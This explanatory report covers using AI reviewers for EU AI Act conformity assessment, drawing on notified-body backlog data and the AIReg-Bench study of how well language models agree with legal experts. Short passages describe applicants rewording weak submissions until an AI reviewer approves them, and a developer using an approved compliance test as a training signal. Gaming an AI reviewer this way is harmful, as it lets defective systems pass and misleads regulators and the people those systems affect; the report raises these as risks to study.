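# Using AI to assess whether AI systems meet legal and ethical requirements

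## What is conformity assessment, and which of its steps could an AI perform?

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. This definition comes from the current edition of ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC, 2020). Examples include a laboratory testing toys for lead and an auditor checking a factory's records before issuing a certificate. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated. It can be as exact as a limit on a measurement or as loose as "safe to use", an example from ISO/IEC 17067, a draft guide to assessment schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025).

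The company that made the product or an outside organisation may do the checking. An assessment body is an organisation that tests, inspects, audits or certifies others. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, checks that assessment bodies are competent and impartial. The applicant is the company that submits a system for assessment, and its submission consists of documents, test results and sometimes access to the system.

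The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Much of the work is comparing long documents with written criteria, which AI systems can now attempt. How much of the work they could take over depends on who has to carry out the assessment and which step is involved.

### Who assesses which systems under the EU AI Act

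The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Technical documentation is the provider's description of how it built, tested and controlled the system. The provider is the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, describes the Act's two procedures for showing that a system meets the requirements in a guide for providers. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system. Under the alternative, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an organization that an EU member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

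The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. A company that sells software for screening CVs and ranking job candidates can't easily escape that label by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by a law firm on Mondaq, treat a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation as playing a decisive role rather than a preparatory one.

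Recruitment is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. For every use on that list except biometrics, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. AESIA reproduces the three checks this involves. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outside assessor has to see the file before the software goes on sale.

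An insulin pump whose software uses AI to set the dose is a medical device, and EU medical-device law already requires a notified body to assess devices with this level of risk. That law is one of the product laws listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has rewritten the assessment rules for this group. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the medical-device law, and the notified body uses that procedure to assess the quality management system and whether the pump meets the AI Act's requirements. Notified bodies already designated under such a product law may do this if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

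Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products instead of using a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Union's 2026 amendment kept this option for products with an AI component, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

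Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications; otherwise they need a notified body. This choice is limited for now because, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

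| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, which for the insulin pump is a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

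The European Union postponed the Act's original dates to these because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also moved machinery out of Section A, so AI in machines will have to meet requirements under the machinery regulation instead.

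The Commission can require notified bodies to assess further Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Under current law, the provider of the CV tool assesses its own compliance, so using an AI to review its file would still be self-assessment.

### How a language model reviews a file

A large language model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developer tunes by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Further training makes it follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. To have such a model review a file, an assessor gives it the criteria, the documents and instructions on how to format the answer. The model produces a finding for each criterion, ideally with the passage that supports it, and then a verdict on whether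 the assessed system meets the requirements. If the file is too long for the model to process at once, other software splits it up or searches it for relevant passages. An AI reviewer is an AI system that judges a submission against criteria in this way.

Suppose the criterion is that the training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The AI reviewer might extract a table of past applicants by age and sex from the CV tool's documentation, report that the table includes almost nobody over 55, and mark the criterion as unmet. That finding would be useful, but it would be based on a description of the tool. If the provider had made the table up, a human or AI reviewer might be unable to tell from the documents alone. Checking the tool itself requires access to it or to the data behind it.

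### The six steps

ISO/IEC 17000 divides conformity assessment into selection, determination, review, decision and attestation, followed by surveillance if the result has to remain valid over time. One person may perform several of these functions, but they are worth separating because "letting an AI do the assessment" means something different for each.

**Selection** is planning and preparation. For the insulin pump, an assessor works out which requirements apply, asks the manufacturer for missing documents and chooses which software versions and patient data to examine. An AI reviewer could sort the submission, match documents to requirements, list the gaps and propose a sample to examine. Some of this work is clerical, but if the AI reviewer leaves out the only test report showing a dosing fault, every later step will proceed without that report.

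**Determination** produces the evidence on whether the product meets the requirements. ISO/IEC include testing, inspection, auditing and the examination of designs in it. A person doing this work may read a risk analysis and then interview the engineers who wrote it. An AI reviewer could do much of the reading, including tedious checks such as whether the error rate in the test report matches the one in the user manual. It could also test some software directly. For the CV tool, it might generate pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name, submit them and compare the scores. For the pump, a technician would have to measure how much insulin comes out, and the AI reviewer would process the readings.

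ISO/IEC standards distinguish a result about the items tested from a statement that the product as a whole conforms. If a laboratory reports that ten pumps delivered the correct dose, its result covers only those ten pumps. Likewise, an AI reviewer's finding that the documentation satisfies one criterion is evidence for someone to weigh in deciding whether the whole system conforms.

In the standard, **review** means that a person checks whether the assessors used the right requirements, followed the prescribed method and gathered enough evidence. When people speak of an AI "reviewing" a submission, they mostly mean a different step, determination. An AI reviewer could compare the assessors' reports with the plan and flag any requirement for which nobody recorded evidence. Judging whether the evidence is strong enough is harder. For example, a twelve-page report on bias testing could pass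 a completeness check even if nobody had tested the important groups.

**Decision** is the conclusion that the evidence does or does not demonstrate that the product meets the requirements. It became a separate term only in the 2020 edition of the vocabulary, and ISO/IEC now call it "the defining activity of conformity assessment". At a notified body, a person makes the decision based on the review, though the standard also allows the same person to review and decide at the same time. This is technically the easiest step to automate, since a language model will produce a yes or no on request, but the model's output would then settle whether the pump can go on sale instead of serving as a proposal.

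**Attestation** means issuing a statement, such as a certificate, that the product meets the requirements. The standard calls this a declaration when the provider of the CV tool issues the statement itself, and certification when an independent body does. Once the decision has been made, the drafting is routine, and an AI could fill in the certificate and check that it names the correct product and version. However, the organisation that issues the statement is vouching that a proper assessment was done.

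**Surveillance** repeats some of the earlier activities so that the statement stays valid. An auditor may return every year or take a new sample from the production line. ISO/IEC also allow continuous surveillance through automated monitoring, which suits software that changes every few weeks. Such changes also matter under the AI Act, because a substantial modification of a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. An AI reviewer could compare each update of the pump's software with the documentation and alert an assessor when a change appears to fall outside what the manufacturer specified.

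Three of the six steps (selection, determination and surveillance) contain the most work that an AI reviewer could plausibly do, and much of that work is reading. The decision step takes less work than any other, but it carries the most authority.

### Three degrees of reliance

It matters how much an assessment body relies on AI, as well as where it uses it. The British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, address this in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a bulletin they issued in March 2026. They expect an assessment body that adopts AI to tell its accreditation body where in the process it uses the AI and how far it relies on it. The bulletin distinguishes three degrees of reliance.

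Administrative support has no influence on whether the product passes. Translation is the standard example. Using AI to translate emails about meeting dates is administrative, but using the same program to translate the pump's technical documentation is not. The assessor will base findings on that translation, and a mistranslated dose limit could change the outcome. The classification therefore depends on how the assessment body uses the program.

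In advisory use, the AI reviewer proposes findings and a person decides. The assessor of the pump might receive the AI reviewer's finding on each criterion, check the passages cited, overrule some findings and then reach a conclusion. UKAS and DAkkS ask for competent staff and for validation, which means testing the AI reviewer on cases with known answers before relying on it. They also ask for safeguards against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

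A decision is delegated when the AI reviewer's verdict takes effect without a person deciding the case. UKAS and DAkkS do not currently permit accredited bodies to delegate decisions. However, their bulletin is addressed to assessment bodies, and the provider of the CV tool, which assesses its own product, is not one.

Advice and delegation are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If an AI reviewer sets aside 150 of the pump manufacturer's 400 documents as irrelevant and nobody opens them, its judgement on those documents is final. The use still counts as advisory because a person signs the certificate. UKAS and DAkkS partly allow for this by basing the strength of the safeguards on how far a body relies on the AI's output in critical steps, and not only on who takes the final decision.

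### False approval and false refusal

An assessment can pass a system that does not meet the requirements (a false approval) or fail one that does (a false refusal). Suppose the CV tool scores women lower than equally qualified men, but the provider's AI reviewer passes it because the documentation describes a bias test in convincing detail. Employers then use the tool on thousands of applicants, few of whom will ever learn why they were rejected. If instead the tool is sound, but the AI reviewer fails it because the bias test is in an appendix under an unfamiliar heading, the provider loses some time while its staff find the mistake.

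Mistakes are more serious with the insulin pump. Approving a pump that overdoses children can kill them, but a strict reviewer can also harm patients by rejecting a pump that works well, because they must then go on using something worse.

A notified body can be right to refuse a product that works well. The Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so a pump that doses perfectly still fails a requirement if its documentation has too little evidence to show this. Refusing the pump would be a false refusal if the documentation did contain the evidence but the AI reviewer missed it.

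People are also more likely to notice a false refusal than a false approval. A manufacturer that believes its pump deserved to pass will object and point to the page the reviewer overlooked. After a false approval, the manufacturer has its certificate and the notified body has closed the case, so the mistake may surface only when patients are harmed or a public authority inspects the product. A notified body that judged its AI reviewer by the number of complaints would therefore learn very little about its false approvals.

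A single accuracy figure is also not enough to judge an AI reviewer. If 90 of every 100 submissions meet the requirements, a reviewer that approved everything would be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would approve all ten systems it should have rejected.

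## What could be gained by letting an AI do the review?

The errors of an AI reviewer have to be weighed against the money and time that human assessment takes now. There is almost no record of this under the AI Act, because its rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices, which notified bodies have been assessing for years. Those figures cover all devices, with or without AI, so we can learn about queues from them but very little about how hard an AI system is to judge.

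### How long assessment takes now

The European Commission pays for a regular survey of all notified bodies for medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *20th NB survey* (2026) reports 32,898 applications and 18,010 certificates under the EU's current medical-device regulation up to the end of February 2026. The applications include some that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and 9,724 were requests to change something already certified. One application can also lead to several certificates, so the gap of almost 15,000 is not the number of applications still awaiting a decision.

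Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that the gap between applications and certificates widened by about 800 during 2025. Team-NB is the association of these notified bodies, and its members have issued about four-fifths of the certificates. Their cumulative applications rose from 20,935 to 25,978 during the year, and their cumulative certificates from 9,683 to 13,953. The gap widened even though manufacturers filed fewer applications than the year before, roughly 5,000 against 6,400.

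The number of conformity assessment staff is flat. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey* (2026) put it at the equivalent of 4,897 full-time posts at the end of 2025, 0.2 per cent more than six months earlier. People with relevant clinical expertise filled only 854 of these posts.

The best figures on how long certification takes come from an earlier round of the survey, *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025), in which all 51 bodies then designated took part. According to IPN's summary of the results, *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), 60 per cent of the bodies typically needed 13 to 18 months after signing the contract to certify both a manufacturer's quality management system and its product. Another 29 per cent needed 19 to 24 months.

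The AI Act will add to this work. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the application of the Act, and that having to employ more specialists would raise these bodies' costs. Public authorities are short of people too. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people work in the evaluation unit at the EU's AI Office, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents and access from developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The unit does not assess insulin pumps or CV tools, but it is small for the work it does have.

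The Commission has meanwhile set deadlines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) gives notified bodies for medical devices these maximum times, for contracts signed from 25 February 2027:

| Stage | Maximum time for the notified body | Pauses allowed for the manufacturer's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Audit of the quality management system | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site |
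| Assessment of the product's documentation | 90 days | 4 |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 |

Pauses don't count toward the deadline. The regulation limits their number but lets the two sides agree on their length. Under the most common procedure, the audit and the documentation assessment run in parallel, so a notified body has 140 days, excluding pauses, between contract and certificate. A body that overruns may not refuse the certificate for that reason alone, so it can't reduce its backlog by rejecting overdue applications.

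### Review or waiting?

An AI reviewer shortens only the time spent reviewing, not the time the manufacturer spends answering questions or producing missing evidence. IPN reports that on average the file is with the notified body for 42 per cent of the process and with the manufacturer for 58 per cent. In a process of 13 to 18 months, that is roughly five and a half to seven and a half months with the notified body and seven and a half to ten months with the manufacturer. On this rough estimate, many notified bodies would have to work noticeably faster to meet the new limit of 140 days, a little over four and a half months.

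Manufacturers also ask for delays before the review begins. At the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that manufacturers asked to submit their technical documentation late, and 20 of those bodies said this happened with more than half of the files. Nearly all said it disrupted their schedules. An assessor who has set aside April to review a pump's documentation may not receive it until June.

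These shares are less reliable than they appear, because only 17 of the 53 bodies had a system that could produce data on certification times. Better figures should be available from 2028, when every notified body will have to publish its certification times and costs each year.

The two kinds of time are linked, however. When an assessor discovers in the fourth month that a test report is missing and asks for it, the manufacturer takes weeks to reply, and by then the assessor is busy with another file. An AI reviewer that found every such gap in the first week could put all the questions into one letter, and asking early could save more time than reading faster.

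Conformo, a German company that sells AI software to notified bodies, says its software has cut the time per documentation assessment by 21.2 per cent in practice. Its press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), puts an assessment at six to ten weeks of reviewer time, with most of the remaining months going to questions and answers. The company did not publish the number of assessments behind the 21.2 per cent figure, a comparison group or an error rate. If the figure is right, the software saves roughly one to two weeks of a process that lasts more than a year.

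Conformo's second figure is a 5.8 per cent increase in the number of files finished. If assessors spent a fifth less time on each file and always had another one ready, they could finish about 27 per cent more. Perhaps the next file often isn't ready, or assessors spend the saved hours on other work. Either way, most of the time saved per file did not go into finishing extra files. Conformo presents fewer rounds of questions as the main benefit but offers no measurement of it.

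The best-known deployment at a regulator is Elsa, an assistant that the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff in June 2025 for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing product labels. The following month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist. Employees have to look up the references to catch invented studies, which uses up some of the time Elsa saves. Like Conformo's software, Elsa is used for advice and does not make decisions, so the savings from both depend on how much checking people still do.

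### What assessment costs, and which part an AI could save

The most often quoted cost figures for the AI Act are forecasts. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite an estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. That estimate dates from 2021 and is based on a draft of the Act, which the EU adopted three years later. Marino and Lane also cite a later estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

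*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes administrative costs, which come from producing and processing paperwork, from substantive costs, which come from changing the product so that it complies. For the CV tool, writing up the bias test is an administrative cost, while collecting data on applicants over 55 and retraining the tool on that data is a substantive one. An AI can take over much of the administrative work. It may also help with the substantive work, but somebody still has to find older applicants to collect data from.

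The savings also go to different people. The maker of the insulin pump pays a notified body, so the maker gains only if that body passes its savings on. The provider of the CV tool does its own assessment, so it pays no fee and has no queue to wait in, and an AI reviewer would save it only staff time. The public benefits from that only if the provider then checks more than it otherwise would.

AI review also has costs, including the validation and competent staff that UKAS and DAkkS expect. A large notified body can spread these costs over thousands of files, but they might use up the saving for a small one with a few dozen applications a year.

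### One standard, and the whole file

Two applicants with the same evidence should get the same answer, but at present even the procedure may differ. The European Commission gives as a reason for its new regulation that practices vary so much between notified bodies that manufacturers, especially smaller ones, compete on unequal terms. When a certificate comes up for renewal, for example, some bodies review a limited set of documents, while others practically repeat the first assessment.

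If every notified body used the same AI reviewer with the same criteria and instructions, some of this variation should disappear, but it is less clear how much that would help. The differences the Commission lists concern price quotations, timetables and the extent of renewal checks, which deadlines and standard procedures can address. An AI reviewer would matter more if different bodies reached different verdicts on the same file, but the Commission has not compared their verdicts. The bodies also buy their own software, and the variation would return if each used a different AI reviewer. If they all shared one, a manufacturer whose evidence it overlooked would face the same mistake at every notified body it applied to.

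A stronger reason to use AI is that it could read everything. For many devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body examines the technical documentation of a representative device and extends the result to similar ones. If a manufacturer makes forty related infusion pumps, an assessor might read the files for four now and a few more in later years. People sample because reading takes so long, but an AI reviewer could go through all forty files overnight. It might notice that the manufacturer had used the same test report for two pumps with different motors, which an assessor who opened only one of the two files would miss.

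The assessor then has to check what the AI reviewer found. If it raises five doubts per file across 40 files, the assessor has 200 to settle, and if most are false alarms, the assessor might have learned more by reading four files properly. The value of having the AI reviewer read every file therefore depends on how often it is right, which is the subject of the next section.

### Checking again after every update

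Software changes much more often than certificates do. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's count, almost 30 per cent of applications were for changes to something already certified. Under the Commission's new limits, a notified body has 30 days to review a proposed change, up to 90 more if the change needs further assessment, and 20 days to issue an amended certificate. A company that releases new software every fortnight would have several more versions waiting by the time the amended certificate arrived.

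Marino and Lane argue that AI systems are becoming too large, and change too fast, for people to keep them compliant, because a system may have changed by the time the assessors finish. They propose using two programs. The first, the Inspector, frequently checks the AI system against the law. When it finds a fault, it sends a diagnosis to the second, the Mechanic, which tries to repair the system, for example by filtering the training data or retraining the model. The Inspector then checks the system again, and the two programs repeat these steps until it finds no faults.

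The provider of the CV tool could run the Inspector before each release and learn the same day that the latest version had begun to mark down applicants with career breaks. An earlier system, *Compliance Cards*, was designed to do part of this. It collected structured information about an AI project and its datasets and models, and used an algorithm to predict in real time whether the project as a whole complied with the AI Act.

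Marino and Lane's proposal is a research plan, and they acknowledge that parts of it don't exist yet. Existing programs either read documents or test models and data, but none does both. The Inspector would need complete, current information about the system, some of it from suppliers the provider has no reason to trust, and nobody has solved the problem of verifying such information remotely. Marino and Lane also concede that their approach works only if a program can measure compliance. Experts haven't agreed on benchmarks for bias or for how interpretable a system should be, and if many cases turn out to be ambiguous, the approach loses much of its value.

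Under the AI Act, retraining a model to fix a fault could also count as a substantial modification, and so require a new assessment, unless the provider had specified the change in advance. An automatic repair could therefore fix the pump's dosing but leave it without certified status. The Inspector is much easier to accept without the Mechanic, when it only alerts people that they should check the system.

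### Early answers and guarded secrets

IPN reports that incompleteness was the main reason for refusing applications, at 39 per cent, followed by devices outside the notified body's remit, at 26 per cent. An AI reviewer could catch both problems before the manufacturer applies, and Conformo already offers manufacturers a free program for checking their documentation. This may be the safest use of AI review, since a mistake at this stage would not lead to a device being certified. But refusals are rare, with only 989 by February 2026, so most of the benefit would have to come from fewer questions during assessments that succeed anyway.

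O'Keefe and Frazier go further and imagine a company's AI system asking a regulator's AI system for guidance and getting a reply almost immediately. A start-up unsure whether its product counts as high-risk could ask and redesign it the next day. Today it might pay a law firm for a non-binding opinion. But the same access would let an applicant keep rewording a weak submission until the AI reviewer approved it, a problem discussed in a later section.

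O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that an AI reviewer could also protect trade secrets. A company may hesitate to show a regulator its training data or source code, fearing that the information will leak or that officials will later use it against the company. Under their proposal, the AI system would read the material and store it securely, and no human regulator would see it unless a dispute made it relevant.

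Others would prefer a reviewer that reports its finding and deletes everything else. That protects the applicant better but leaves everyone else less protected. If the pump later overdoses a child, investigators will want to know what the AI reviewer saw, and a record of only "requirement met" won't show that. Storing the material under seal avoids this problem, but the company then has to trust whoever guards the copy. The assessment body also needs assurance that the code the AI reviewer read is the code in the pump. This is the same problem of verifying from a distance that Marino and Lane describe as open.

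### Cheap compliance as an argument about policy

Some legal scholars think that cheap AI review should change which laws we are willing to pass. Ohm (2025) goes furthest in *Toward Compliance Zero*, where he expects AI to push the cost of compliance so close to zero that legislators can stop treating it as an objection to new rules. His main example is the AI Act. To comply, companies must read a law as long as a novel, track dozens of kinds of information, analyse datasets and write long technical documents. He argues that language models can do at least part of each task.

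Ohm's claim is narrower than his title. By compliance burden he means paperwork and office work, including work that takes judgement, but not the changes to products and behaviour that a law requires. He also accepts that AI agents cost money to run, that rules requiring people to consult one another are hard to automate, and that cheap compliance might lead legislators to write laws too complicated for anyone to understand.

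Some people doubt that language models are good enough for the job. Ohm replies that if AI is too error-prone for simple compliance work, it plainly needs regulating. That may be a reason for regulation, but if the sceptics are right, companies will still bear the full cost of following the rules.

O'Keefe and Frazier share some of Ohm's optimism but think he neglects timing. They usually disagree about AI regulation, one favouring more of it and the other less. They argue that the choice between safety and innovation is hard partly because compliance is expensive. Regulating too early burdens companies, especially start-ups, while regulating too late allows avoidable harm. As AI gets better at compliance work, the same level of safety costs less and the choice becomes easier. But costs haven't fallen yet, and a legislator who regulates today in expectation of those savings risks leaving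 companies to pay if they don't come.

One proposal is the automatability trigger, a clause that delays a law until AI can do most of the compliance work. The example given is an imaginary American law against exporting AI models that would help amateurs engineer a pathogen. It would come into force one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell whether the law covered a model, with no more than 1 per cent false positives and 1 per cent false negatives. The system would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every affected company on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could check. These numbers are placeholders. By contrast, the EU's postponement of the AI Act only replaced fixed dates with later ones.

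A trigger of this kind caps the cost of compliance for every company, whereas the usual thresholds for computing power only exempt small ones. It also gives software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools, which should bring the tools sooner.

The obvious danger is that people are harmed before AI can do the review. O'Keefe and Frazier admit this. In a shorter version of their argument, Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they partly answer it by arguing that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That is plausible for engineered pathogens, but it fails for the CV tool. A crude ranking program from ten years ago can discriminate against women, and its victims would have to wait for protection until somebody built a good enough AI reviewer.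 Most of the high-risk uses in the AI Act seem more like the CV tool than the pathogen.

The trigger also depends on the Secretary making a determination. O'Keefe and Frazier note that nothing in their sample text requires the Secretary to do so, so a government hostile to the law could never make one. They add that it would be hard to measure how much an AI tool saves a company, and that a malicious developer could use the approved test as a training signal to build the kind of model the law forbids.

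A second proposal is to reward companies that properly use approved compliance tools with fewer inspections or with a presumption, open to challenge, that they have complied. This would give companies a strong reason to adopt the tools. It would also make each false approval more harmful, because inspectors would look less often at the companies the tools had passed.

### Would cheaper review bring more submissions?

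If AI made assessment quicker and cheaper, companies would probably submit more products, though nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI review. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* mentions a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, which found that more than half of medical-device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the current rules. Some of those products would presumably come back. Patients might be glad of them, but they would add to the queue for assessment.

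Applicants also have AI, and a manufacturer that can use it to draft a change application in an afternoon has less reason to save up its changes for one large application a year. Its files may well get longer too, since extra pages take almost no effort to write.

Suppose a notified body's assessors finish 100 files a year, and an AI reviewer saves them enough time to finish 127. If files also become easier to draft and manufacturers submit 130 a year, they will wait as long as before. More products will be assessed, which is a gain. But to shorten the queue as well without adding staff, managers will have to let assessors spend less time on each file and leave more of it to the AI reviewer.

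## How accurately do AI reviewers judge compliance?

Nobody appears to have published error rates for an AI reviewer on real AI Act submissions. Few such submissions exist yet, and companies rarely make their technical documentation public. The closest evidence comes from a test on invented documentation. Other studies cover related tasks, such as answering questions about the Act, judging medical-device files and searching AI systems for hidden flaws.

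### A test on 120 invented extracts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give the same verdicts on technical documentation as people with legal training. Marino and Lane, who proposed the Inspector and the Mechanic, both worked on it.

Paying experts to write the documentation would have cost too much, so the researchers used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model first generated descriptions of AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam proctoring. It then generated ways each system could break one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finally, it wrote the passage of documentation that the provider might give an assessor. The researchers intended a third of the 120 extracts to show compliance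 and the rest to show a violation. They asked for subtle violations because those in early drafts had been far too obvious.

Six people scored the extracts, with three people scoring each one. They were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, and all listed regulation as a specialism. A score of 1 meant a very low probability that the system complied with the article, and 5 meant a very high one. The instructions allowed about twenty minutes per extract. The scorers also rated how believable the extracts were, giving a median rating of 4 out of 5.

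Ten language models available in 2025 then did the same task. They received the extract, a description of the system, the text of the article and almost the same instructions, but unlike the people, they couldn't look anything up. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree, but it makes a reviewer that approves nearly everything look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each answer, and 1 when they always agree. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, for 21 AI judges, average percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6, 24.0 and 10.4 points on three general benchmarks.

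On a five-point scale it also matters how far apart two scores are. Weighted kappa, in the version that Marino and colleagues used, penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance. Scores one point apart cost 1, two points apart 4, and four points apart 16. The calculation is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual total penalty ÷ total penalty expected by chance)

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863, so its penalty was about 14 per cent of that expected by chance. It matched the median human score on 72 of the 120 extracts and was within one point of it on all but seven. The table shows seven of the ten models.

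| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the human median | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

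The last two columns matter more to an assessment body than the first. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 54.2 per cent of the extracts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7 per cent lower, so nearly all its errors favoured the applicant. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o scored extracts too high about twice as often. A notified body comparing them on kappa alone would see little difference, but GPT-4o would probably let through more defective systems.

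The ranking also changes if the scores are converted to pass or fail, because a model can be off by a point on many extracts and still classify most of them correctly. Marino and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as a pass and computed F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of passed systems that deserved to pass with the share of deserving systems that passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, seventh of the ten models on kappa, had the highest F1 at 0.913, and o3 mini had the lowest at 0.736.

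### Asking for harsher reviews

Asking GPT-4o to be stricter made it less lenient but no better at telling good systems from bad ones. The researchers replaced the standard request for "rigorous but fair" scores with a request for critical scores that were "harsh but fair", a change they tested only on this model. On average, its scores had exceeded the human median by 0.458 of a point, and this fell to 0.125. However, its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average distance from the human score grew from 0.558 to 0.642.

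Withholding the text of the law lowered scores more. GPT-4o's kappa dropped to 0.654 when it received only the article number, even though its training data presumably included the AI Act. Legal training didn't make up for a model's small size. Saul-7B and Saul-54B, two open models specially trained on legal text, scored 0.183 and 0.596, both below o3 mini.

### How far these scores carry over to real assessments

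The experts disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two reviewers, was 0.651 for their scores. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions. One of the six experts scored about 0.9 of a point too low on average and another 0.6 too high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Three experts scored one credit-scoring extract 1, 5 and 5, giving a median of 5. If the first expert had noticed a real violation, a model that noticed it too and also scored the extract 1 would have received the largest possible penalty. Part of this disagreement comes from the meaning of the criteria, which the next section discusses.

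Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 can't be compared directly, because they are different statistics and a median of three scores is steadier than any one person's score. A fairer comparison puts the model in one expert's place and checks whether its scores are closer to the remaining experts' scores than that expert's were. The researchers did this for three of the annotators on 60 extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. On this narrow task, at least one 2025 model did as well as a person with legal training, though few of the annotators were specialists in the AI Act, because such specialists are scarce.

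Real documentation is harder to assess than the extracts in AIReg-Bench. A model wrote the extracts to illustrate particular violations, so the relevant facts are all there in clear professional prose. In the documentation of a real insulin pump, the one sentence that matters may be in an appendix that an engineer wrote for another purpose. Real documentation can also contain lies or leave out details. The instructions for inventing the violations in AIReg-Bench ruled out both faults and produced only flaws in the system itself.

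Each extract also dealt with a single article, and each model judged it in one pass. Compliance experts told the researchers that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor can ask for the data if the account of a bias test is unclear, but the models had to score the extract as written.

Compliance is also harder to judge in long documents. Some evidence for this comes from a different kind of review, checking draft Chinese national standards against rules on structure, scope and wording. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) reports that a single model often misses problems or describes them imprecisely, because it has to understand the whole document, apply detailed rules and compare distant sections all at once.

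Small error rates also add up across requirements. The AI Act sets out its requirements for high-risk systems in seven articles. Suppose a system complies with all seven, and an AI reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the system has about a 30 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong flag.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun AIReg-Bench with 2026 models. These would probably score higher, but disagreement among the experts limits how closely any model can agree with them.

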